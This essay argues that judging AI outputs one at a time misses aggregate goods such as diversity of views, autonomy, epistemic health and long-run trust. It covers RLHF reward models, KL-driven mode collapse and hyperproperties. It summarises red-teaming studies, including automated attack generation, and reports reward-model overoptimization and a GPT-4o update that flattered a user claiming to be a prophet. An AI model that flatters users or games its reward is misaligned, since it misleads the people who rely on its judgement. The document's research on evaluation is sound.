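# Goods that do not show when AI outputs are reviewed one at a time

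## Adversarial review and the goods it can overlook

Output-level review means judging an artificial intelligence (AI) system by its outputs one at a time. A reviewer rates an answer, compares it with another, or tries to provoke a bad one. Developers use these judgements to train chatbots and to test them for safety. The method suits faults that a reader can see in a single answer, such as an insult or a recipe for poison, but it is less suited to effects that appear only across many answers. If a million people ask a chatbot the same question and all receive the same sensible answer, public debate may become narrower even if nothing is wrong with any of the answers.

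Variety of that kind is an *aggregate good*, meaning something valuable that belongs to a set or history of outputs, or to their effects, rather than to any one output. Users' autonomy, epistemic health (how well people and groups form, check and correct their beliefs) and long-run trust are also aggregate goods. A review can miss them because of what reviewers look at, which stems from how developers train these systems.

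### From human judgements to a score

An *objective* is what developers train or tell a system to achieve. Nobody can write a formula for a good answer to every possible question, so developers commonly estimate one from human choices. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard method. People see a prompt with two answers and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a *reward model*, a second model that gives each answer to a prompt a single score. They then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher. OpenAI's InstructGPT, which set the pattern in 2022, used 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the final adjustment.

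The usual link between choices and numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons. If r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ is

P(y₁ over y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% predicted probability of being chosen, and a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer a probability of 73%. Training penalises the reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's actual choice, which pushes the scores of chosen answers above those of rejected ones. Adding ten points to every answer's score would not change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between scores.

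The chatbot is a *policy*, a way of responding that sets how likely each output is for each input. The last stage of training seeks the policy with the highest average score, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Lambert points out that this is simpler than most reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) in two ways: the reward usually applies to one complete response, and that response usually doesn't affect the next prompt. Developers can model longer conversations, and some do, but the standard set-up treats a year of daily visits from one person as several hundred unrelated prompts.

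The score is only a proxy for what people want, and optimizing it too hard makes the two diverge. In one experiment that Lambert reproduces, researchers split a set of comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and then trained a chatbot against the first model. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first reward model stopped carrying over to the second. The public saw a related failure in April 2025, when an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o extremely flattering. It responded with admiration to a user who reported feeling like both "god" and a "prophet". Lambert attributes this to human comparisons, which can overweight support and confidence relative to accuracy.

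### Searching for what the score leaves out

Developers need not wait for users to find such gaps. *Adversarial search* means looking on purpose for outputs that the objective scores highly and people reject. As a procedure it runs like this:

1. Find an output with a high score.
2. Show it to people.
3. If they reject it, work out what they object to, and treat the objection as a sign of a value missing from the objective.
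4. Amend the objective, with a new term or with corrected examples.
5. Repeat against the amended objective until the search stops turning up outputs that people reject.

If nobody can find a high-scoring output that people reject, the reviewer concludes that the objective leaves out nothing important. The whole method depends on this inference, which does not hold for aggregate goods, as the next section proves.

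Adversarial review works much better for abusive and dangerous text. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, hired 324 crowdworkers to talk with an AI assistant and "make the AI behave badly". At each turn the workers saw two replies and chose the more harmful. The researchers used these choices to train a model that scored replies for harmlessness. They then had the assistant draft 16 replies at each turn and showed the workers only the two with the best scores, so the workers were looking for harm in replies the model had rated least harmful. This version was the hardest to attack at every model size, though it often stayed harmless by being evasive. Assistants trained to maximise the score became harder to provoke as they grew from 2.7 billion to 52 billion parameters. The researchers never defined "harmful", and could leave that judgement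 to the workers because the harm was visible in the reply.

An amendment can also be a separate score. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a safety reward model used alongside one for helpfulness. Expert annotators supplied the safety model's comparisons, on prompts and completions chosen for their harmful intent.

Programs can do much of the work of finding and correcting a reward model's errors. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, train a policy to produce low-quality answers that a target reward model scores highly, then add those answers to the reward model's training data. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, start with a policy trained on reversed preferences, so that it writes answers people would dislike. They steer it, word by word, towards continuations the reward model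 scores highly. They keep the bad answers that outscore good ones, label them correctly and retrain the reward model. The retrained model was more robust, on average, to tricks such as padding and misspelt harmful words. Two language models, not people, checked that the bad answers were bad, although Pathmanathan and Huang say human labelling could follow.

### Violating a value and omitting one

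When a reviewer rejects an output, the training objective may be missing a value, or the model may have violated a value the objective already includes. Suppose a chatbot explains how to make a nerve agent. If the reward model gives the explanation a low score, the objective already counts against it, and the developers need better training or a filter. If the explanation scores highly because nothing in the objective concerns danger, more training towards the same score will produce more such explanations. A reviewer can begin to tell these cases apart by checking the output's score.

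A high score is not conclusive, however, because an objective may include a value but measure it badly. *Does the Competitive Component of Adversarial Self-Play Improve Legal Reasoning?* (2026) gives a clear example. The researchers wanted to reward legal arguments that survived an opponent's rebuttal, and they measured survival by citations to a list of correct authorities. A strong opponent cites the law on the other side, so its rebuttals did not affect the measure, and the reward checked only how well the argument's citations matched the list. A manual test on two cases revealed the flaw, and the researchers concluded that the reward itself needs adversarial audits.

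Pathmanathan and Huang applied automated search to reward models that were already meant to measure harmlessness, and they found and repaired errors in that measurement. Their success is good evidence that adversarial search improves the measurement of a value people have already put into the comparisons, but much weaker evidence about values that nobody put there.

### What red-teaming usually examines

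Most adversarial review is called *red-teaming*, which means organised attempts by people or programs to make a system produce bad outputs. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) traces the term to the US military of the 1960s, which used a "red team" to model the behaviour of the Soviet Union. Computer security adopted the idea, and AI developers borrowed it from that field.

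The first large red-teaming studies of language models date from 2022. Ganguli and colleagues relied on people, while Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) automated the process in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. One model wrote half a million questions, a chatbot answered them, and a classifier flagged 18,444 of the replies, or 3.7%, as offensive. When the researchers trained the questioner to provoke more offensive replies, the rate passed 40%. By then 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", such as asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. Human testers also narrowed their focus in the exercises that Feffer, Sinha and colleagues examined. Crowdsourced teams short of time kept returning to the risks for which bad outputs were easy to produce, so harder ones could go untested.

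Red-teaming has since become routine, and its scope depends heavily on who writes the instructions. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods, then ran 22,500 simulated attacks, varying only the instructions and the target model. Naming a different area of harm shifted the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24, compared with about 1.31 for switching the target model. They conclude that an exercise "cannot certify the absence of harms it never prescribed".

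A reviewer normally sees a prompt and a reply, a pair of replies, or a single conversation. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 76 research papers on red-teaming, of which 66 reported an attack success rate. This is the share of attempts that an evaluator, usually a program, judged successful. Twenty-three papers gave no definition of harm. Eleven measured diversity, but only among the attacks. These counts cover academic papers, and companies may do more than they publish.

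Even early adversarial review sometimes looked beyond single replies. Perez and colleagues also compared how often the chatbot spoke offensively about different groups of people, which no single reply could reveal, and they tested whole dialogues, where offensive replies tended to become more common as an adversarial exchange went on. But a classifier still judged each reply separately, and the researchers then compared the rates. This method finds an uneven spread of bad replies but would miss a fault in a collection of replies that are each good.

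Several critics have noted how narrow adversarial review is. In its account of a December 2024 workshop on AI testing, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, observes that most exercises test one model in isolation, at one moment, apart from the downstream consequences of its outputs. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) similarly criticises the neglect of the larger systems in which models operate. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) blame red teaming's military origins. If a threat is defined as a hostile person trying to break the system, the exercise has no obvious place for harms that build up through ordinary use.

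### Four goods and where they lie

**Diversity of views** is the variety of positions, arguments and ideas across many answers. Suppose a hundred pupils are asked to argue for or against compulsory voting, and each uses a chatbot to help write a clear and fair essay built on the same argument. Their teacher would find nothing wrong with any single essay and would notice the problem only after reading several. Red-teamers have begun to acknowledge this issue. *DAMAGeR*, a tutorial on red-teaming (Nagireddy, Feffer and Baldini, 2025), lists "algorithmic monoculture", the dependence of many decision-makers on the same algorithm, among the things red-teaming cannot address.

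**Autonomy** is a person's capacity to form their own aims and make their own decisions. It shows in one person's history. Someone might ask an assistant what to cook, later how to answer a difficult message from a sister, and later whether to take a job, and get sound advice every time. After two years, this person may no longer decide anything without asking, or may have handed over the dull choices and kept more time for the ones that matter. The same request could come in either case, so a reviewer who sees only that exchange can't tell which has happened.

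**Epistemic health** is about how people and groups handle their beliefs, which is different from the accuracy of what they read. For example, suppose everyone in an office used to check the monthly figures by hand, but an assistant now summarises them, nearly always correctly, and the staff gradually stop checking. Their beliefs about the figures may be more accurate than before, but when the assistant makes a mistake, they all adopt it and nobody catches it. Each person has lost the habit of checking, and the group now has one check instead of several independent ones.

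**Long-run trust** is a property of a relationship over time. It is healthy when people rely on a system about as much as it deserves and continue to do so as they gain experience with it, so both too much and too little trust are failures. A writer might show every draft to a chatbot and hear each time that the draft is strong. Any one of those verdicts might be right. But after the twentieth, the writer realises that the praise carries no information, and the earlier verdicts lose their value too, including the deserved ones.

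Each of these goods can also be harmed in ways that show in a single output. A reply that urges a lonely user to stop talking to friends undermines the user's autonomy, and any competent reviewer will reject it. Feffer, Qian and colleagues included "autonomy harm" among the three areas their simulated attackers pursued, and had a judge model score each response separately. That design can catch the reply about friends, but it would pass the two years of sound advice, because every piece of it deserves its high score.

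## Why searching single outputs cannot reveal a missing good

Adversarial search stops when nobody can find a high-scoring output that people reject. If the missing good is diversity of views, the search can stop whether diversity is high or absent. An example with one question and two possible answers is enough to prove this mathematically.

### The proof for diversity

Suppose people ask a chatbot whether voting should be compulsory, and it has two good answers. View 1 argues in favour and view 2 argues against. Both are accurate and fair, and reviewers would accept either. The policy then consists of two probabilities, p for view 1 and 1 − p for view 2. If the answers score r₁ and r₂, the average score is

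J(p) = p·r₁ + (1 − p)·r₂.

With more answers, the average score is still the sum of each answer's probability times its score. This sum is *linear* in the policy, so if a developer tosses a coin to decide which of two policies answers each user, the combined average is exactly halfway between the two policies' averages.

No score assigned to individual answers can have an average that always equals a policy's diversity. A policy that always gives view 1 has zero diversity, so the score for that view, s₁, would have to be zero. The same is true of s₂ for a policy that always gives view 2. A coin toss between these two policies produces an even mix of views, whose average score would then also be zero, even though its diversity is positive.

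The proof applies to any measure of diversity that is zero for the two one-view policies and positive for the mix. It also rules out a score that only ranks policies in the right order. The even mix's score is the average of the two one-view policies' scores, so it can't exceed both. At best, a developer can give the two answers equal scores, but then every policy ties, including those that have dropped a view.

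A developer can make single-output scores favor a mix of views by deciding in advance who hears which view. A score may depend on the prompt, so the developer could reward view 1 for users with even account numbers and view 2 for the rest. The highest-scoring policy would then split users evenly. But these scores would not measure diversity, because the reverse split is just as diverse and would get the lowest score. A score that took account of what other users receive, as some training methods do, would avoid this problem, but it would no longer judge an output on its own.

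Researchers have proved related limits for systems that act over many steps. Çelikok, van de Meent and Oliehoek (2024), in *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory*, describe a policy by how often it reaches each situation and takes each action there. The standard objective is linear in those frequencies, but objectives that favour a wide spread of behaviour are nonlinear. A lemma they take from Zahavy and colleagues shows that for some nonlinear objectives, no fixed reward for each situation and action gives the same best policies. The best policy may also have to act at random, which the standard objective never requires.

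How serious the limit is depends on what a reward has to do. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) considers two standards. The first requires only that a reward make one chosen policy optimal. This is always possible for a policy that takes one fixed action in each situation, but a policy that produces an even mix of views doesn't do that. The second standard, which is much harder to meet, requires the reward to rank all policies correctly. Skalse and Abate prefer it because training in complex settings rarely reaches the exact optimum, so the order of the imperfect policies matters. If a developer has several rewards to balance, a single reward can reproduce the desired ranking only when that ranking comes from a weighted sum of those rewards. Except in trivial cases, this rules out "raise whichever score is lowest" and "maximise the second score once the first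 reaches a threshold".

Skalse and Abate also examine requirements about what a system *could* do, such as always being able to return to its starting point, and find that ordinary rewards typically can't express these either. Users' autonomy is similar, since it includes what a person could still do without the assistant. Skalse and Abate's results concern rewards that depend only on the current situation and action, whereas a score for one person's whole year of conversations could account for growing dependence. But the average of such scores would be linear in the mix of histories, so it still could not measure variety between people.

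### How training can remove a view

An objective that ignores diversity might be expected to leave it alone. In fact, training can reduce it sharply. In the standard method, the penalty for drifting from the starting model is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, multiplied by a strength τ. If π₀ is the starting policy and π the trained one, developers maximise

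Σ π(y)·r(y) − τ · Σ π(y)·log(π(y)/π₀(y)),

where both sums run over all answers y. To find the best policy, differentiate with respect to each π(y), using a multiplier λ to keep the probabilities adding up to one:

r(y) − τ·(log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1) + λ = 0.

Solving for π(y) gives

π*(y) = π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/τ) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026), which sets out this derivation, describes the result as the starting policy "exponentially" tilted by the reward. The constant disappears when one answer's probability is divided by the other's:

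π*(1)/π*(2) = π₀(1)/π₀(2) × exp((r₁ − r₂)/τ).

Suppose the starting model gives each view half the time, view 1 scores 0.1 higher, and τ is 0.02. The exponent is 5, and exp(5) is about 148, so the trained chatbot gives view 1 in 99.3% of its answers and view 2 in 0.7%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 0.1 means people prefer view 1 in only 52.5% of comparisons. The table shows the effect of this slight preference at different penalty strengths.

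| Penalty strength τ | Share of view 1 | Share of view 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 47.5% |
| 0.1 | 73.1% | 26.9% |
| 0.05 | 88.1% | 11.9% |
| 0.02 | 99.3% | 0.7% |

At τ = 1 the chatbot reproduces the division of opinion among the people who compared the answers. A weaker penalty exaggerates that division. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, describe 0.001 as a commonly used strength. At that setting the same gap makes the preferred answer more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. Researchers call this concentration on one or a few outputs "mode collapse." GX-Chen and colleagues argue that it follows from solving the training problem correctly, so more computing power or better optimization would not prevent it. They also cite experiments in which such training improved quality but reduced diversity.

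The form of the penalty matters less than its strength. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) analyses a version that swaps the roles of the two policies in the KL divergence. In the example above, its formula gives a split of about 91 to 9, which is still lopsided, though less so than 99.3 to 0.7. View 2's share also shrinks towards zero as the score gap grows relative to the penalty. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) uses a KL penalty and a bonus for randomness, partly to avoid mode collapse. A KL penalty stops any answer's probability from falling to zero, but a pupil who asks about compulsory voting is still very unlikely to see a view that appears once in 150 answers.

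Equal scores offer some protection because, as GX-Chen and colleagues point out, the best policy then keeps the starting proportions, whatever the penalty's strength. A model that started at 80 to 20 stays there, so the penalty preserves an unbalanced mix just as it does a balanced one. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) has a proposition that, with no penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on a single correct answer. That policy is only one of many optima, because any mix of equally scored correct answers earns the same average.

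Training can still favour one of those optima. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse training on the average score alone. The push an answer receives is its current probability times its advantage, which is how far its score exceeds the current average. Suppose a chatbot gives one good answer 60% of the time, an equally good one 30% and a poor one 10%. The two good answers have the same advantage, but the more common one gets twice the push, so its lead grows. Sinha and colleagues call eventual collapse onto one answer inevitable. Their equation allows an exception when every answer has the same score, because the push is then zero, but real chatbots nearly always have some worse answers.

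Simulations in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) show a similar loss with the penalty in place. The models were very simple and chose each symbol based only on the one before. With a penalty strength of 0.02, 99.6% of outputs were valid on average across eight random starting models. Entropy, a measure of spread that is zero when a policy always produces the same output, fell to 0.23. The formula for the best policy assumes a model that can represent any distribution, and these models could not, so equal scores may protect diversity less in practice than the formula suggests.

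### What the search finds after training

If a reviewer runs an adversarial search on the chatbot that now gives view 1 in 99.3% of its answers, they will find that view 1 has a high score, view 2 scores almost as well, and people accept both. The reviewer finds nothing to amend and concludes that the objective is complete. The search would end the same way if the split were 50 to 50 or 100 to 0, even with more reviewers or cleverer attacks, because it uses only an output's score and whether people reject it, and neither depends on how often the chatbot produces that output.

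If the reviewer suspects a problem anyway, the developer could subtract 0.1 from view 1's score to restore the tie, since the procedure allows an extra term in the score. From an even start, the best policy would then be an even mix, because the penalty, unlike the average score, isn't linear in the policy. But the correction has to be extremely precise. With τ at 0.02, view 2 stays above 40% only if the remaining gap is smaller than about 0.008. At that gap, people would choose the favoured answer in about 50.2% of comparisons. Measuring such a small lean with a standard error no larger than the lean itself takes roughly 60,000 comparisons of this one pair.

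### Requirements on sets of runs

Computer scientists had already met this kind of problem in security. In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) use the word *trace* for a record of one run of a system. Many requirements apply to each trace separately. For example, a system obeys the rule "never write to the network after reading a file" if every run does. But if a company promises that the average response time over all runs will be under a second, whether one slow run is acceptable depends on the others. Clarkson and Schneider call a requirement on the whole set of runs a *hyperproperty*. If a run is one prompt and its answer, diversity of views is a hyperproperty of a chatbot.

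Clarkson and Schneider's theory shows how much evidence it takes to establish that a system has breached a requirement. One such requirement is "treat like users alike". If two people in the same circumstances ask the same question and only one is warned about a drug interaction, those two answers establish a breach, and no later answer can undo it. A requirement is *k-safe* if any breach shows conclusively in at most k runs, so "never insult the user" is 1-safe and "treat like users alike" is 2-safe. Clarkson and Schneider prove that checking a k-safe requirement on one system is equivalent to checking an ordinary requirement on k copies running side by side. A reviewer can therefore keep the usual method but look at k outputs at a time. Taken literally, however, "treat like users alike" would forbid a chatbot from giving similar users different views, so the reviewer must first decide which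 differences count as unequal treatment.

Christakis, Eniser and colleagues (2022) automated such checks in *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models*. In one of their examples, a bank's model that rejects a loan application should still reject it if the applicant's income falls. Their program generates related inputs, runs the model on each and compares the outputs. It found violations in 33 of 52 pairings of a requirement with a model. One requirement, for a simulated moon lander, involved 20 runs. Methods that look for bad outputs can thus find faults that no single output contains, provided someone has stated how the outputs should relate.

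"Several views occur" is a different kind of requirement. No finite sample can refute it, because however many identical answers a reviewer has read, the next one might differ. Clarkson and Schneider use the term *hyperliveness* for requirements that no finite observation can refute. Their examples include "some run terminates" and the promise about average response time, since enough additional fast runs could always bring the average within the limit.

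A sample can still make it improbable that a requirement of this kind is met. If view 2's true share is q, the chance that n independent answers all miss it is (1 − q)ⁿ. After 29 answers without view 2, a reviewer can rule out a share of 10% or more with 95% confidence. Ruling out a share of 1% or more takes 299 such answers. In the example where training has reduced view 2 to 0.7%, a reviewer who reads 100 answers has about an even chance of never seeing it. A single appearance is enough to satisfy "several views occur", so that requirement is very easy to meet. A minimum share for each view would be more useful, but no finite sample can strictly confirm or refute a share, so the reviewer must rely on a statistical estimate.

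Reviewers might replace such a requirement with one they can check on a single output. Clarkson and Schneider note that a limit on the response time of every run would be an ordinary safety requirement, though stricter than the promise about the average. For views, the equivalent is to require every answer to present both sides. This is easy to check and often desirable, but a hundred pupils could still all receive the same two-sided essay. Another substitute comes from error-correcting codes, where any two code words must differ by some minimum amount (Finkbeiner 2025, *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*). A single pair is enough to show that this rule has been broken. Applied to essays, it would catch copies at once, but no chatbot with more users than there are views could satisfy it.

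An update that only removes some of a system's possible runs can't break an ordinary requirement that every run satisfies, but it can break a hyperproperty. Clarkson and Schneider describe a program that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, choosing among them unpredictably. The possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. A version that always outputs the secret bit produces only outputs the original could have produced, yet it reveals the secret. Similarly, an update can make a chatbot's varied answers uniform without adding any new ones. A reviewer who had approved every answer from the old version would have no reason to reject any from the new one.

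### Four reasons a loss can stay hidden

Reviewing outputs one at a time misses diversity because diversity isn't a sum over outputs. It can also miss a good because each output's effect is too small to notice, comes later, or happens through other people's behaviour. Whether detection is impossible or only hard depends on whether an observer who knew every consequence of every output could give each output a fixed number so that the numbers add up to the total gain or loss. For diversity, the observer could not, so no judgement of single outputs, however well informed, can find the loss. Where the observer could, the reviewer lacks information, and better measurement may supply it.

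Small effects are mostly hard cases. The classic illustration is the philosopher Derek Parfit's Harmless Torturers, from his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers* (McMahan 2021) retells the case with a thousand torturers, each of whom presses a button that gives each of a thousand victims a shock too slight to feel. Each victim receives a thousand shocks at once and suffers agony for eight hours. An inspector who examined a single press would find no victim who could notice it. If each torturer instead gave all thousand shocks to one victim, the inspector would see the cruelty immediately, although the victims would suffer just as much.

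One objection holds that an inspector finds nothing wrong with any single output because nothing is wrong with it. If a victim can't distinguish one level of pain from the next, no single button press makes anyone worse off, and an act that is certain to make nobody worse off is permissible. By the same reasoning, each of a chatbot's answers would be harmless, and a critic could not blame the eventual damage on any of them.

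Elga (2023) answers this objection in *Against the no-difference argument* with a pair of lotteries. In the example, a machine acts on a victim at power levels from 0 to 1,000. Neighbouring levels feel the same, but the top level is horrible. Lottery A picks a level from 0 to 999 at random, and lottery B picks one from 1 to 1,000. Each ticket gives one level more in B than in A. If one extra level never makes the victim worse off, moving the victim from A to B is certain to do no harm, so it should be permissible. Yet both lotteries give the same chance of each level from 1 to 999. The only difference is that B has a one-in-a-thousand chance of level 1,000, while A has the same chance of level 0. B is plainly worse, and choosing it for someone else is wrong. So at least one of the objection's two assumptions must be false: that an unnoticeable step never makes anyone worse off, or that an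 act certain to make nobody worse off is always permissible.

Elga's argument does not settle which assumption to give up. Parfit believed that harms could be imperceptible, so he rejected the first. In 1984 he nevertheless advised appealing to what the torturers do together, because more people would accept that explanation. In a 1988 draft, *What We Together Do*, he concluded that this appeal is never needed. If that is right, each small act causes its own share of the harm, and an observer who knew all the shares could add them up.

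A reviewer can't observe those shares directly, but an experiment can estimate their total. Suppose each chatbot answer lowers a user's confidence in their own judgement by 0.01 points on a 100-point scale, the effects add up, and users' scores have a standard deviation of 20. By a common rule of thumb, a trial that gave each user one answer would need about 64 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. After a thousand answers, the difference would be 10 points, and 64 people in each group would be enough.

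Adding up small effects can still mislead. McMahan imagines another thousand people, the Inflictors, who press similar buttons but have no victims in common, and for this comparison he supposes that each shock is just perceptible. A million people then feel one faint shock each. The separate pains add up to the same total as in the torturers' case, but nobody is in agony, and McMahan judges each Inflictor's act less seriously wrong. The difference is that the torturers' shocks fall on the same people. If the damage to a person grows faster than the number of small effects, no fixed number for each output can represent it, and even the all-knowing observer would need that person's history.

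Delay can also make a loss hard to detect, though not impossible. A tutoring chatbot that gives a pupil a finished solution may look more helpful today than one that gives a hint, and the harm may appear only in next month's exam. If researchers follow up with pupils and find that each finished solution lowers exam results by the same amount, developers can include that amount in the answer's score. But if the fiftieth solution does more damage than the first because the pupil has stopped trying, the damage depends on the sequence of answers and cannot be attributed to any one of them.

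Reviewing outputs one at a time can account for some effects that run through other people, but not all of them. If a chatbot helps someone write a cruel letter that hurts a neighbour, the reviewer doesn't see the neighbour's reaction, but a score for that letter could include the likely harm. A recommendation of a quiet mountain path is harder to score. It is good advice for one walker and bad if ten thousand others receive it for the same Saturday, so its value depends on how often the chatbot gives it, and a fixed score cannot capture that. Çelikok and colleagues show how close this case is to diversity, drawing on a proof that any objective of the spread-favouring kind they study is equivalent to a game in which each member of a large population earns a reward that depends on what the whole population does. When the other people are users of the same system, an effect that runs through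 their behaviour can therefore be as invisible in single outputs as a loss of diversity.

### What output-level review can still find

Reviewing outputs one at a time is still useful because it catches harms that show in a single answer. It can also pick up warning signs of slower harms, but only after a follow-up study has linked a type of answer to later harm. Reviewers can then search for that type.

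A reviewer can also use scores to predict a loss of diversity. The reviewer needs several acceptable answers to a question, their scores, their probabilities under the starting model and the strength of the penalty. The formula for the best policy then gives how far training will favour one of the answers. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this in a simulation with two groups of good outputs, one scoring higher and the other more likely at the start. They calculated that the preference between the groups would reverse at a penalty strength of about 0.132, and it did reverse between 0.15 and 0.10. The formula describes the best possible policy, so a chatbot whose training stops early may keep more variety than predicted. The reviewer also has to think of comparing two good answers, which an adversarial search gives no reason to do.

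## Choosing what to review instead of single outputs

Reviewers can keep adversarial search if they change what it examines. Instead of looking for one high-scoring answer that people reject, they look for a set of answers, or a year of one person's conversations, that people reject although every answer in it scores well. Somebody has to choose this larger *unit of review*, meaning whatever reviewers see and may reject, and the choice depends on which good might be missing. The review has five steps:

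1. List the goods that the objective may leave out.
2. For each good, name the unit that carries it, such as a set of outputs, one user's history or a population.
3. Write down the causal path from the model's behaviour to the good.
4. Fix a *baseline*, the comparison that shows whether a measured value is high or low, and decide what would count as worse.
5. Run the adversarial search on that unit. Reviewers see a batch of answers, a timeline or a population summary, and they may reject the policy even if they would accept each answer.

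Researchers have argued for most of these steps separately, usually out of dissatisfaction with tests that stop at single replies.

### Why static tests fall short

*Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calls a test *static* if it judges fixed inputs and outputs in isolation, whoever does the judging. It identifies three shortcomings of static tests. The tests usually cover a single exchange, while beliefs, habits and attachments change over many sessions. They also treat users as interchangeable, although people differ in expertise, dialect and state of mind, and models adapt their replies to these differences. Finally, they lack *construct validity*, meaning their scores don't measure what evaluators want to know. A classifier can find manipulative wording in a reply, but only a study of people can establish whether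 the wording changed anyone's decision.

Ibrahim and colleagues propose three principles. First, evaluators should build scenarios from what users want and how they work with the model. For example, a person might rely on an empathetic chatbot for mental health support and put off seeing a professional, or an employer might trust a biased recommendation and make a discriminatory hire. Neither is the hostile user that red-teamers usually imagine. Second, evaluators should trace the causal link from the model's behaviour to its effect on people. Third, they should choose how to involve people, because live experiments, logs of real conversations and simulated users differ in realism, control, cost and ethical risk.

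Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, use the term *trajectory neglect* for underestimating harms that depend on a history of use because assessors concentrate on vivid catastrophes, isolated outputs or identifiable incidents. Static tests encourage this mistake. In the paper's example, someone repeatedly asks an assistant whether a quarrel proves that other people can't be trusted. Every reply is sympathetic, plausible and within the rules, but over many sessions the assistant learns which explanation the user accepts and offers more of it. An assessor who sampled the replies and found nothing unacceptable could not conclude from that sample that the system was safe for sustained use.

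Li and colleagues give three reasons why such harms escape notice. First, a gradual loss of confidence leaves no record comparable to a dangerous answer, which anyone can inspect. Second, the cause is hard to establish, since someone who is isolated while using an assistant may have started using it because of that isolation. Third, researchers must choose an outcome, a duration and a comparison before they can measure the change.

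Li and colleagues' position paper is about what safety evidence covers, and they acknowledge that it doesn't show that sustained use harms people. They call the quarrel an illustration, and they use social media as a guide to possible mechanisms without assuming that chatbots have the same effects. They don't rank slow harms above existential threats. They also warn against treating every change in a user as damage, because people often seek advice to change, and they cite studies in which AI companions briefly reduced loneliness. An assessor therefore has to name an adverse outcome and connect it to the use of the system, which is done in steps 3 and 4.

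### Finding candidate goods

When reviewers examine outputs one at a time, each rejection points to a value that may be missing. Reviewers looking for an aggregate good have to find candidates elsewhere.

Theory can suggest some of the things to review. A political theorist who values public argument has a reason to examine the range of arguments that citizens hear, even before any citizen complains. The people a system affects can suggest others. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a system's immediate outputs from the longer-term consequences of its use, and recommends consulting people outside the developer's organisation about those consequences. These people can point out unexpected uses or a gradual decline that benchmarks miss.

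Complaints are especially useful for harms that develop within one person's history. According to *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that developers should optimize language models for well-being, families of harmed users report weeks of growing reliance, social withdrawal, lost sleep and grandiosity, and rarely a single catastrophic reply. These families could not use a complaint form that requires the user to paste in the offending answer. Li and colleagues want users to be able to report a sequence instead.

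*Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (Cha, 2026) argues for collecting users' accounts continuously. Cha argues that many audits rest on three doubtful assumptions: that auditors can specify harms outside real use, that members of a demographic group experience them alike, and that harms stay the same over time. The argument covers only harms that people can notice and report, which excludes most losses of diversity because each user sees only their own answers. A pupil with a clear, fair essay has no reason to complain that ninety-nine others have it too. Cha also warns that asking users to teach a system what harms them takes labour and reduces their privacy, and that this burden falls most heavily on marginalised groups.

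A tester who approves two hundred replies in a row but still feels that something is wrong has noticed something the rating form doesn't record. At the end of each session, the person running the review can ask testers what bothered them about the replies as a group. An answer such as "they all sound like the same person" doesn't prove there is a problem, but it gives reviewers a possible pattern to test for.

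Research on earlier technologies suggests other goods to examine. Li and colleagues cite research on social media in which approval of people's moral outrage made them more likely to express outrage later, which suggests examining how feedback shapes what people say next. They also cite a study that found the link between social media use and momentary well-being was positive for some adolescents, negative for others and weak or absent for the rest. That finding is a warning about method, since an average over those adolescents would have hidden the ones who fared badly.

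### Matching each good to a unit

The right unit is the smallest one in which the good could be present or absent.

| Good | Unit that carries it | What reviewers see | Possible baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity of views | Answers to many people on one question | A random batch, side by side | Human answers to the same question |
| Autonomy | One user's history | A timeline of requests and decisions | The same person's earlier habits, or similar people without the assistant |
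| Epistemic health of a person | One user's history | A timeline of claims the user accepted, checked or corrected | The person's checking before they used the assistant |
| Epistemic health of a group | A population | A summary of who checks what, and of how errors spread | The group before it adopted the assistant |
| Long-run trust | One user's history, with the system's record of being right | A timeline of reliance next to accuracy | The reliance that the accuracy would justify |

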